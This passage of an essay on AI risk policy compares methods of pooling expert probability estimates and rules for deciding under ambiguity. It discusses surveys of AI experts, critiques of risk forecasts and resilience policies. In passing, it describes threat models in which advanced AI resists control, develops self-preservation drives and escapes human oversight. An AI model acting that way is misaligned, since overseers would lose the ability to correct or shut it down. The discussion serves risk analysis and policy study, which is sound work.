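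| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 90% | 23.2% | 5% | 6.1% |
| The same without the 90% | 6.5% | 3% | 1.9% |
| All five, with 0.0001% in place of 0.1% | 23.2% | 5% | 1.6% |

Without the expert who says 90%, both means fall by a factor of more than three. If the lowest estimate were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the geometric mean would fall from 6.1% to 1.6%, while the other two figures would stay the same. If it were exactly 0%, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the other four experts said. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), which compares ways of combining forecasts by language models, adopts the convention that the pooled forecast is 0 if any forecast is 0 and none is 1. This convention would be useless for the AI Impacts surveys, where the 5th percentile of answers in 2023 was 0%. Anyone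 who wants a geometric mean of those answers must first replace the zeros with some small number, and the choice of that number affects the result.

The choice of method can determine whether a programme goes ahead. In the earlier example, a $100 billion programme that removes 0.1% of the risk breaks even at a probability of 2.9%. With all five experts included, every method gives an estimate above that threshold. Without the expert who says 90%, the arithmetic mean is well above it, the median is barely above it, and the geometric mean is below it. If the programme removes 1% of the risk, the threshold is 0.29% and the choice of method makes no difference in any row of the table.

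### What each method assumes

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out the conditions under which various pooling rules give the correct probability. The arithmetic mean is correct if the estimates describe alternative cases, only one of which applies. Suppose that exactly one of the five experts is right about AI and that each is equally likely to be that one. In 5,000 such situations, with each expert right in 1,000, catastrophe would follow in 1 + 10 + 50 + 200 + 900 = 1,161, or 23.2%. The geometric mean of the odds would give only about 307.

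*Average probabilities, not log odds* adds an objection to the geometric mean. Suppose that exactly one of three outcomes must occur, and that each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds assigns 32.5% to every outcome, for a total of 97.5% when it should be 100%. A reader suggests in the comments scaling the figures up until they add to 100%, but then the probability of the first outcome rises just because somebody also asked about the other two. In a survey on AI, the pooled risk could change if the organisers split "catastrophe" into extinction and permanent disempowerment.

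The geometric mean has a different justification. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets it as an average of the experts' evidence, measured by how far that evidence should move a person's odds. If one expert's evidence cuts the odds by a factor of 100 and another's leaves them unchanged, the pooled odds fall by a factor of 10. Pooling this way is sensible if people who give extreme probabilities usually know more. In the comments on *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a reader describes a simulation in which experts watch the same evidence accumulate but stop at different times. Those who watch longest know most and tend to give the most extreme probabilities, so averaging log-odds predicted better than averaging probabilities. The reader also reports that log-odds averages and medians beat arithmetic means on single yes-or-no questions at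 Metaculus, a forecasting website.

This track record is a reason to take the geometric mean seriously, but it comes from questions that were eventually resolved, where forecasters could learn to correct their habits. Someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at one in a million may have strong evidence, or may only mean that it won't happen.

The median protects against a few wild answers. If nine people say that a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning and a tenth says 1 in 10, the arithmetic mean is about 1%, and anyone who relied on it would waste a great deal of money on tickets. But the person who disagrees may be the only one who has checked. In another example from the same discussion, ten people estimate how likely a person is to catch, within a year, a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine guess a tiny probability from the length of the sequence.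 The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19, and says 1 in 10. The estimates are the same as in the lottery example, so no rule based only on the numbers can be right in both cases.

Sometimes the right answer lies outside the range of the estimates altogether. Suppose two experts start at 50%, collect independent evidence, and each arrive at 25%. Each has evidence that divides the odds by three, so together the evidence divides them by nine, and the combined probability is 10%. If they had started at 10% and each risen to 25%, the combined probability would be 50%. In general, with o₁ and o₂ for the experts' odds and π for their shared starting probability, the combined odds are

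o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π) ÷ π

In earlier studies cited by Tammet and colleagues, a related adjustment improved forecasting tournament scores by pushing the pooled probability further from 50%. Doubling the pooled log-odds of the five experts would turn 6.1% into 0.4%. That would be hard to defend here, because experts on AI risk mostly weigh the same published arguments, and counting those arguments again for each expert who has read them would exaggerate their strength.

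### Whether means mislead

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay by a writer with a background in health economics, claims that "means are misleading" when people multiply several probabilities they are very uncertain about. The essay draws on a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk. It divides the path to catastrophe into six steps, from strong incentives to build advanced AI to a loss of control complete enough to be an existential catastrophe. Each respondent estimated the probability of every step, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

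Multiplying the average answers gives a risk of 18.7%. The essay then took a randomly chosen respondent's answer for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and their geometric mean was 1.6%. The results bunch at the low end because one low answer makes the whole product small, and high answers can't offset it because no probability exceeds 100%. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, even before the sixth answer is included.

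The method comes from work on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humanity has seen no sign of alien civilisations. If a coin toss decided whether the universe contains ten billion of them or none, the average would be five billion, but it would not be surprising to see none. The essay is right that neither possible universe would contain the average number.

However, the argument doesn't carry over to expected loss, because an average of probabilities is itself a probability. If a coin toss decides whether the risk is 3% or 33%, the chance of catastrophe is 18%. In the essay's simulation, about 5% of the results put the risk at 50% or more. These results alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, so it cannot be 1.6%. A geometric mean may be a reasonable way to pool several people's opinions about one step, but if each simulation result represents a world that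 might be the real one, the overall probability is the arithmetic mean of the risks in those worlds.

The spread still matters for other decisions. A programme may work only if the risk is moderate, and research that could distinguish a low-risk world from a high-risk one may be worth funding, as the essay recommends. The essay also accepts that most measures that are cost-effective at the higher figure are still cost-effective at 1.6%, which is more than five times the 0.29% threshold.

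The low figure also depends on the model. The model draws each step's estimate from a different respondent, which ignores any tendency for people who give a high answer to one question to give a high answer to the next. Such a tendency would raise the average product. The model also treats all six steps as necessary, so it leaves out any route to catastrophe that skips one. The essay limits its claim to this six-step chain and calls for further work on the model's structure.

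### What disagreement is evidence of

Pooling lets an outsider use the experts' opinions as data. Philosophers have asked how the experts themselves should respond to the disagreement. They call two people epistemic peers on a question if both have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. For example, two equally skilled engineers who study the same drawings of a bridge are peers, even if one concludes that it will stand and the other that it will fall.

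On the conciliatory view, both engineers should become less confident, because at least one has made a mistake and neither has an independent reason to think it was the other. In the most demanding version of this view, each should give her colleague's opinion as much weight as her own. On the steadfast view, an engineer who has read the drawings correctly may keep her conclusion, because the drawings still support it despite her colleague's mistake.

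Conciliation seems to require people to give up well-founded beliefs whenever someone equally competent disagrees. Its supporters should apparently doubt conciliation itself, since able philosophers reject it. Steadfastness allows only the engineer who read the drawings correctly to keep her conclusion, but the one who misread them feels just as sure. The advice is therefore of little use to an engineer who can't tell whether she read them correctly.

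For AI risk, the steadfast and conciliatory views lead to very different budgets. The concerned and sceptical groups in the adversarial collaboration put the risk at 20% and 0.12%. If both moved to the arithmetic mean, about 10%, the concerned group's estimate would halve and the sceptics' would rise more than eightyfold. A sceptic who stayed at 0.12% would approve the $100 billion programme only if it removed at least about 2.5% of the risk. One who moved to 10% would require 0.03%, and one who moved to the geometric mean of odds, 1.7%, would require about 0.17%. Conciliation therefore favours investment under both methods, but much more strongly with the arithmetic mean.

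Few forecasters move this far in practice. According to the report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid for successful persuasion. The participants may have been steadfast, or they may have refused to regard their opponents as peers. Even the conciliatory view does not require anyone to defer to a person who is less informed or a worse judge.

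A finance minister is more like the owner of the bridge than like either engineer. Unless she studies the arguments herself, she has no judgement of her own to be steadfast about. If the experts are peers, she has no reason to favour one over another, so she should give their estimates roughly equal weight. Whether they are peers depends on where their disagreement comes from.

### Why AI experts disagree

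Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those he had emailed. Two-thirds were academic researchers, and most of the people he invited had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He asked how well they knew certain ideas and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

The answers formed two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the second see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect it to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

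Many respondents did not know the ideas behind the second view. Instrumental convergence is the claim that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation. Some 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which refers to methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving system, compared with 41% of the rest.

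Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with its premises. His data support this only modestly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which means that one accounts statistically for about 5% of the variation in the other. It is also unclear which causes which, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. About a tenth of the sample worked on AI safety, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that supported the study. They would both know the terms and be worried, which could by itself produce part of the correlation.

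Field's own experiment is a more direct test. He gave each participant one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't discuss existential risk. Views shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to distinguish the effect from chance. A few minutes' reading is a weak substitute for knowing a subject, so the result doesn't rule out his explanation, but it does make it unlikely that just showing sceptics the argument would persuade them. Both sides also had gaps in their knowledge, since the most concerned participants knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

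Participants disagreed about the danger but agreed on some points. While 43% thought people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth held both opinions. Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

The adversarial collaboration traced many of the disagreements between its two groups to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. If that is right, more facts about AI systems will resolve only some of the disagreement, at least until events contradict one of the worldviews.

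Both studies are relevant to the choice of pooling method. If future systems will either be tools that people can switch off or agents that resist control, the estimates describe alternative cases and should be combined with an arithmetic mean, weighted by how plausible each case is. A minister who gives the agent view a 20% chance of being true, and puts the risk at 20% if it is and 0.1% if it isn't, arrives at about 4%. That is above all but the most demanding of the thresholds calculated earlier, even though she thinks the sceptics are probably right.

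### Shared errors and unrepresentative experts

Pooling cancels errors only if they differ from person to person. Suppose that the typical error of one respondent is σ and that any two respondents' errors have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of the arithmetic mean of n answers is then

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

If the errors of the 1,580 respondents to the latest AI Impacts survey were uncorrelated, the typical error of their mean would be about a fortieth of one person's. A correlation of 0.25 would raise that to half, and more respondents would barely reduce it. Researchers who read the same papers and attend the same conferences may well have correlated errors, but nobody can measure the correlation without knowing the true risk.

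Experts' errors can also share a direction because of who becomes an expert. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to take up AI research, and people who think it may destroy the world are more likely to work on safety. In the survey behind *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the 14 self-described experts gave an average risk of 39.1%, compared with 23.2% for all 42 respondents, and the essay attributes the gap to this kind of selection. Selection makes agreement within a group weaker evidence, but it does not show that the group is wrong, since people convinced of a danger by good arguments also have a reason to work on it. There may be pressure in the other direction too, because researchers whose careers depend on AI have a motive to think it safe.

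One possible remedy is to rely on trained forecasters instead of specialists. Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, where training in combining information and avoiding bias improves accuracy and specialists have often done worse. In the 2022 tournament, three-quarters of the superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1% or less, while a quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more. But a good record of forecasting elections and wars a year or two ahead is limited evidence of skill at judging an unprecedented technology over eight decades.

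The AI experts' estimate also has a large effect on the pooled figure even when the superforecasters get much more weight. Suppose a government gives the superforecasters' median of 0.38% nine times the weight of the experts' 3%. The weighted arithmetic mean is then 0.64%, and nearly half of it comes from the experts' estimate. To bring the mean close to 0.38%, the government would have to give the experts almost no weight.

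### The case against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think weighting and pooling cannot make these estimates reliable. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that stating a probability does not make it credible. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. They see only three ways a forecaster could supply such evidence for AI risk, and they reject all three.

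The first way is to reason from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, whom statisticians call the reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, but for car accidents the choice might change the result by only 20% or so. For extinction through AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

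A forecaster could instead rely on a well-founded theory. Nobody has seen a large asteroid strike Earth, but astronomers can still estimate the risk. They have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate from an impact's energy to its frequency, and can use physics to estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. No comparable theory covers technological progress and government. Some researchers estimate the computing power that human-level AI would need from the number of computations in a brain, but this method rests on a far weaker assumption and does not address loss of control.

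That leaves subjective judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the explanations that participants in the 2022 tournament gave for their forecasts. Hardly anyone used a quantitative model to estimate the chance of a bad outcome once powerful AI exists, and most speculated as anybody might.

A good record can be a reason to trust a forecaster who states no method, except about rare events. The essay illustrates this with two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she would give a one-in-a-million event a probability of 1%. The logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, rates forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. F is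 the better forecaster, but it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance that his score is better than G's. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

The numbers are large because only 1% of G's forecasts differ from the truth, each by less than one percentage point, while luck on all the other questions affects both scores much more. Much of the difficulty comes from the test's design. If both forecasters predicted the same events, luck on the questions where they agree would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough. If every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,100 would be enough. A forecaster who gave 1% to each of 300 independent one-in-a-million events would almost certainly see none of them happen, which would be unlikely if her forecasts were right.

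Forecasters can thus detect overestimates of rare events when they have hundreds of comparable events to test them on. Human extinction has no comparable events, and nobody could score the forecast afterwards. The conclusion about AI therefore rests on this lack of comparable events, and the scoring example supports it less than the figure of a hundred million suggests.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring inflates the estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then occurs suffers an infinite penalty, so a forecaster with a wide range of possible figures has a reason to report one from the upper part. They note that such scores reward forecasters for reporting the mean of their range, when the median may be closer to what they believe. But the mean is the right figure for calculating an expected loss, so an estimate that is higher for this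 reason is not biased for that purpose.

### Legitimacy and the burden of proof

Part of the essay's argument is more about politics than accuracy. As Narayanan and Kapoor understand liberal democracy, the state must not restrict freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that forbids a company to release an AI model for anyone to download and modify burdens the company and its users. It owes them an explanation, and a forecaster's intuitive estimate of a 10% risk does not provide one.

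The essay therefore places the burden of proof on those who call for restrictions. They must justify their probabilities and answer the suspicion that these are too high. The essay acknowledges reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, but sets them aside because nobody is using low estimates to justify restrictions.

The argument from legitimacy is strongest against bans and pauses. It is weaker against safety research, which governments fund from taxes, as they do other research whose value is uncertain and disputed by reasonable people. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, but they object to large spending increases justified only by an estimated risk of 1%.

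A burden of proof determines who must give reasons before the state uses force, which is a sensible rule for courts and regulators. But it provides no evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, so a government's decision not to restrict AI because nobody has met the burden does not show that AI is safe.

### Replies from defenders of forecasting

Defenders of forecasting answer that nobody can avoid making forecasts. Someone who calls a risk "negligible" or "not urgent" has also made a claim about the future, in words that different people understand differently. Critics of forecasting make such claims too. When a senior American official described herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, Narayanan and Kapoor remarked that this was about a thousand times too high to count as optimism, which implies that an optimist's figure would be about 0.015% or lower. They did not offer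 0.015% as an estimate, but if someone used it as one, the $100 billion programme would have to remove about a fifth of the risk to break even.

Forecasts can also be useful when there is no clear reference class. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. Their estimate rose to 70% on 11 February 2022, two days after a news outlet published an article saying that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. This is a single success, and wars have many more precedents than the loss of control over AI, but it is evidence against a general rule that governments should ignore numerical judgments about unusual events.

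When forecasters state numbers, others can also check whether they revise their estimates in response to events. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million and thinks a serious AI-enabled attack on a power grid is very unlikely, while another puts the risk at 10% and expects such an attack. If the attack happens, the first should raise her estimate a great deal and the second hardly at all. Forecasters can build a track record by predicting these earlier events, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that predicting milestones in AI is worthwhile. A good record on milestones would show that a forecaster has some understanding of how AI develops, but not whether she is right about the last step, from powerful systems to catastrophe, where much of the disagreement lies.

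*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* says that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader objects in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident of that. The reader accepts that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but asks why they should not also have to do some good if it is high.

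A second reader raises a problem that neither side has solved. To estimate what an intervention would change, a forecaster needs some idea of what would happen without it. This is simple for an asteroid, because its path doesn't depend on human plans. AI has no clear baseline, because making a system do what its users want is part of making a product that sells. A forecast of AI development without safety work would therefore have to assume that companies don't care whether their products work.

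Narayanan and Kapoor make a sound case against treating 5% or 10% as a measurement. No method supports the difference between those figures, and adding respondents or changing the pooling rule does not provide such a method. A government that chose a pause over a research programme because the pooled estimate was 2% rather than 0.5% would be relying on precision that the estimates don't have.

But because of the same lack of method, a confident claim that the risk is below 0.29%, the threshold for a $100 billion programme that removes 1% of it, is equally unsupported. If a government is 97% sure the risk is practically zero and thinks there is a 3% chance that it is 10%, its overall estimate is 0.3%, just enough to justify the programme. The $3 trillion slowdown in the earlier example breaks even at about 0.9%, so to justify it the government would have to give the higher estimate a 9% chance.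 As the example of the aliens shows, a high estimate should not be given even a 3% chance merely because somebody has stated it. Its weight should depend on the arguments for it, so the government has to examine those arguments rather than rely on a pooling formula.

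## Choosing without agreed probabilities

A government may examine the arguments about AI carefully and still conclude that any probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 30% is defensible. Decision theorists call this ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about which probabilities are right, as distinct from known odds like those of a fair die. It is also called deep uncertainty or Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. Some rules for choosing under ambiguity use no probabilities, while others use a range of them.

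### Known and unknown odds

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) illustrates ambiguity with two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. Urn A holds 50 of each colour, while the mix in urn B is unknown. A person chooses an urn and a colour, draws one ball, and wins $100 if it matches that colour. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to draw from urn A whichever colour they choose.

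No single probability can explain these choices. Someone who would rather bet on black from urn A than from urn B must think that urn B gives black less than half the time. Since she also prefers urn A when she bets on red, she must think that urn B gives red less than half the time too. But every ball is red or black, so the two probabilities have to add up to 100%.

The urns come from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961), which argues that many reasonable people make such choices deliberately and consistently. They act as if the worst outcome were somewhat more likely than their best estimate, though they don't expect it to happen. The statistician Leonard Savage made the same choices when Ellsberg tested him, even though they violate Savage's own axioms of rational choice.

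A driver's risk of an accident is like a draw from an urn with known odds, while the risk of an AI catastrophe is more like a draw from an urn with unknown odds. But a government can't decide what to do about AI from a dislike of unknown odds alone, because the results of a safety programme or a ban are also uncertain.

### Three options and their losses

The losses in this table are invented, in arbitrary units. AI is "dangerous" if it will cause a catastrophe unless somebody prevents it.

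| Option | Loss if AI is benign | Loss if AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1,000 |
| Fund a safety programme | 1 | 601 |
| Halt development | 300 | 310 |

The programme costs 1 and removes 40% of the catastrophic loss. The halt costs 300 in lost benefits and removes 99% of it.

If p is the probability that AI is dangerous, the expected losses are 1,000p for doing nothing, 1 + 600p for the programme and 300 + 10p for the halt. The programme has the lowest expected loss if p is between 0.25% and about 51%. Doing nothing has the lowest expected loss below that range, and the halt does above it.

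### Rules that use no probabilities

Under maximin, the decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. Wald (1950) defined the rule as minimising the largest expected loss, and thought it generally reasonable when the probabilities don't exist or the experimenter doesn't know them. The largest losses for the three options in the table are 1,000, 601 and 310. Halting development has the smallest of these, so a government that follows maximin halts development.

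Wald also showed that, under general conditions, a choice of this kind is best for someone who holds a particular set of probabilities, which he called the least favourable. In the AI example, the least favourable probability of danger is 100%. The government is therefore acting as if it were certain that AI is dangerous, even though it may seem to have taken no view on the probability.

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) called maximin "utterly untenable for statistics" and gave the example of a person who suspects her ladder is defective. Replacing it costs 1 unit, while using it gains 1 unit if it is sound and loses 10 if it is not. Because the worst outcome of using it is a loss of 10, maximin requires her to replace it. This holds however many tests suggest it is sound, since no test removes the possibility of a fall. Similarly, a government that applied maximin to the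 AI example would halt development even after decades of reassuring evidence, unless the evidence ruled out danger completely.

Savage's alternative, now known as minimax regret, was to minimise the largest regret. An option's regret is the difference between its result and the best result available in the same circumstances. Buying a new ladder has a regret of 2 if the old one was sound, and using the old one has a regret of 9 if it was defective. Suppose that a free test is right nine times out of ten. If the person uses the old ladder only when it passes, her largest expected regret is 0.9, compared with 2 if she buys a new one regardless, so under this rule the test does affect her choice.

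In the AI example, the best result is 0 if AI is benign and 310 if it is dangerous. Doing nothing has a regret of 0 if AI is benign and 690 if it is dangerous. The programme's regrets are 1 and 291, and the halt's are 300 and 0. The programme ranks first because its largest regret, 291, is slightly smaller than the halt's 300 and much smaller than the 690 for doing nothing.

Adding an option can change this result even if the government does not adopt that option. If somebody proposes a stricter halt that removes the danger completely and costs 300.5 whether or not AI is dangerous, the best result if AI is dangerous becomes 300.5 instead of 310. This raises the programme's largest regret from 291 to 300.5. The original halt's largest regret is still 300, so the government now chooses it over the programme.

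The full version of Savage's rule also lets the decision-maker choose at random. The government could then do better by funding the programme with 51% probability and halting development with 49% probability, which gives an expected regret of about 148 whether AI is benign or dangerous. Few voters would accept such a decision being made at random.

Savage did not think the rule suited every problem. He imagined an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Because minimax regret ignores what people know about probabilities, it implies that one should toss a coin to decide whether to accept, even though Savage expected his readers to be confident that such engines would still be in use. He found the rule most acceptable when the largest regret it allows is small compared with what could go wrong under the alternatives. In the AI example, a regret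 of 291 is not small compared with 300, so by his standard there is little reason to follow the rule.

### Rules that use a range of probabilities

Governments usually know something about the odds, even if they can't agree on one figure. Gilboa and Schmeidler propose a rule for a person who regards a whole set of probabilities as possible. She finds the lowest expected utility of each option across the set, then chooses the option for which it is highest. If she thinks urn B could contain anything from 40 to 60 black balls, a $100 bet on either colour from it has a lowest expected value of $40, compared with $50 from urn A, so she prefers urn A.

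They derive the rule from axioms about preferences. One of these is that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. A person who faces urn B can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, which gives her exactly a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Under standard expected-utility theory, she has no reason to value this protection, but the new axiom allows her to.

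When every option does worse if AI is dangerous, as in the AI example, each option's lowest expected utility comes from the highest probability in the set. If the set runs from 0.1% to 30%, the expected losses at 30% are 300 for doing nothing, 181 for the programme and 303 for the halt. The government therefore funds the programme, which has the smallest loss.

The choice therefore depends on the top of the range, which the axioms do not determine. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. At 70%, the expected loss is 421 with the programme and 307 with the halt, so a government that used this range would halt development. If it included every published estimate, the expert with the highest one would in effect set its policy.

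Ellsberg suggested a less extreme rule that gives some weight to the best estimate and the rest to the worst case. With a best estimate of 5%, a worst case of 30% and equal weights, the government would act as if the probability were 17.5%, which is well within the programme's range.

Doubts about the remedy can matter as much as doubts about the danger. Suppose the programme costs 1 unit and might remove anything from 0% to 40% of the loss. Its worst expected loss is then 301, compared with 300 for doing nothing, so a government that followed Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would reject it despite a good chance of saving far more than 1 unit. The government would fund the programme if it could be sure of removing at least 0.34% of the loss.

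A longer procedure, called robust decision making, deals with many uncertain figures at once. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed it at RAND, an American research organisation, for problems such as long-term environmental policy. Analysts start with a proposed policy, instead of the usual agreed forecast, and use a computer model to test it in thousands of possible futures. They look for conditions shared by the futures in which the policy fails, revise it to protect against those conditions, and test it again. They prefer a policy that does reasonably well in most plausible futures to one that is ideal in a single future. Such a policy often includes signs to watch for and changes to make if they appear.

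In the AI example, this procedure would vary the probability of danger from 0.1% to 30% and the programme's effectiveness from 0% to 40%. Across these ranges the programme always does better than the halt, even when it achieves nothing, because a halt is worth its cost only if the probability exceeds about 30.3%. The programme does worse than doing nothing when both the probability and the effectiveness are low. At a probability of 1%, it must remove at least 10% of the loss to repay its cost. But the most the government can lose by funding the programme is the 1 unit it spends, and it could reduce that loss by paying in stages and stopping if the research produces no results.

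A wider range of probabilities would change the result. If the probability of danger could be 70%, the programme would do far worse than a halt in some futures. Robust decision making shows which assumptions a choice depends on, but people still have to decide which futures are plausible enough to test.

### When disagreement changes the choice

Disagreement about the probability matters to an expected-value decision only if the estimates fall on opposite sides of a threshold. In the AI example, the thresholds are 0.25% and about 51%. Two experts who put the probability at 1% and 40% should both support the programme, even though their estimates differ fortyfold. Two others who put it at 0.2% and 0.3% should disagree about whether to fund it.

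Most of the survey medians fall between the thresholds, including 0.38% from the 2022 superforecasters, 10% from AI Impacts and 25% from the summit attendees. The exceptions are the sceptical group in the adversarial collaboration, whose 0.12% would favour doing nothing, and the three Chalmers professors, whose 60% to 80% would favour halting development. These comparisons are loose because p in the example is the probability if nobody intervenes, and most of the survey questions did not specify that condition.

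The thresholds depend on the costs, so experts who agree about the danger can still disagree about what to do. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Expected value | Maximin | Minimax regret | Worst case from 0.1% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | Programme from 0.25% to 51% | Halt | Programme | Programme |
| Programme removes 30% of the loss | Programme from 0.33% to 43% | Halt | Halt | Programme |
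| Halt costs 100 | Programme from 0.25% to 17% | Halt | Halt | Halt |
| Halt costs 700 | Programme above 0.25% | Programme | Programme | Programme |
| Programme costs 150 | Nothing below 30%, halt above | Halt | Halt | Nothing |

If a halt costs 700, the programme is better than a halt under all four rules, even maximin. If a halt costs 100, someone who puts the danger at 5% and someone who puts it at 20% disagree about whether to halt. An expensive programme is never the best choice, because it costs too much for optimists and does too little for pessimists.

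The case for cheap safety work therefore depends less on the choice of rule than the case for a halt does. At a cost of 1, the programme is better than doing nothing under maximin, minimax regret and the worst-case rule. It is also better under expected value unless the probability of danger is below 0.25%, or below 0.33% if the programme removes only 30% of the loss. However, minimax regret favours the programme over a halt only if the programme removes more than about 39% of the loss.

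### The precautionary principle

Many laws and treaties deal with uncertain dangers through the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong forms. Under the weak form, a lack of scientific certainty about threats of serious or irreversible damage is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Governments adopted this form for environmental harm in the Rio Declaration of 1992. An AI safety programme easily satisfies it. The weak form is also an argument against waiting for experts to agree before spending anything, but it doesn't determine how much governments should spend.

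The strong form of the precautionary principle prohibits any activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters have shown that it is safe. For AI, this would mean a halt that could last indefinitely, since nobody knows how to prove that a future system is safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle rules out every option, because precautions carry risks too. A drug regulator that demands more tests protects patients from dangerous drugs but also keeps effective drugs from patients who may die without them. Sunstein thinks the strong form seems to give clear guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

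In the AI example, the cost of 300 for a halt might include deaths from diseases that AI would have helped to cure, and a greater chance of some other catastrophe, such as a pandemic that AI could have helped to stop. A supporter of the strong form would then have to show that the halt is safe.

Sunstein keeps a narrower principle for cases where the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can reliably estimate its probability. He thinks regulators may then be justified in taking special measures against that outcome, but they should choose cost-effective measures and consider whether these create catastrophic risks of their own. This principle clearly supports the safety programme. It supports a halt only if no cheaper measure would remove enough of the danger and the halt would not create a comparable danger.

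### Resilience and the reduction of uncertainty

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the use of risk probabilities in policy. They propose an alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. "Normal" here means comparable to electricity or the internet. Such technologies can transform society, but this takes decades, and people keep control of them. On this view, the main dangers come from people who misuse AI, for example for terrorism or to exploit others for profit.

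Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they might be wrong. This creates a dilemma for governments, because some defences against one kind of future make the other worse. For example, what they call nonproliferation limits who can obtain powerful AI, through licences, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download. This might help contain a superintelligent system. But if AI is a normal technology, nonproliferation would concentrate power in a few companies, and a flaw in one widely used model would affect everyone who relied on it. Computer worms exploited a similar weakness in the 2000s, when so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Open release spreads both power and the means of defence, but could put a superintelligence beyond anyone's control. A compromise between the two doesn't work well, because it could fail in both futures.

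*AI as Normal Technology* recommends that governments prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. One such policy is to reduce the uncertainty. Governments could fund research on how criminals actually use AI, require companies to report failures, and support joint studies by researchers with opposing views. The paper calls for more research funding for this purpose and says that in this area, unlike in others, "compromise is healthy".

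Experts also disagree about how much research can reduce the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further study could establish this. For example, astronomers in early 2025 gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and more measurements settled the question. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, instead compares AI to nuclear war, because the outcome will depend on billions of decisions about how to use AI and on the actions of hostile people, which no measurement can settle in advance. On this view, research would still be useful, but governments should expect less certainty from it.

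The other main policy is resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. *AI as Normal Technology* sorts measures for resilience into four groups:

- Protection for the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- Preparation for later defences, including research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers and more technical expertise in government.
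- Direct safeguards, such as early warning systems, defences against known risks and legal protection for whistleblowers.
- Measures that spread AI more widely, such as open releases and competition between developers.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies and hope that people with very different views of AI can support them. They admit that the fourth could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still cautiously recommend it, provided governments are ready to change course.

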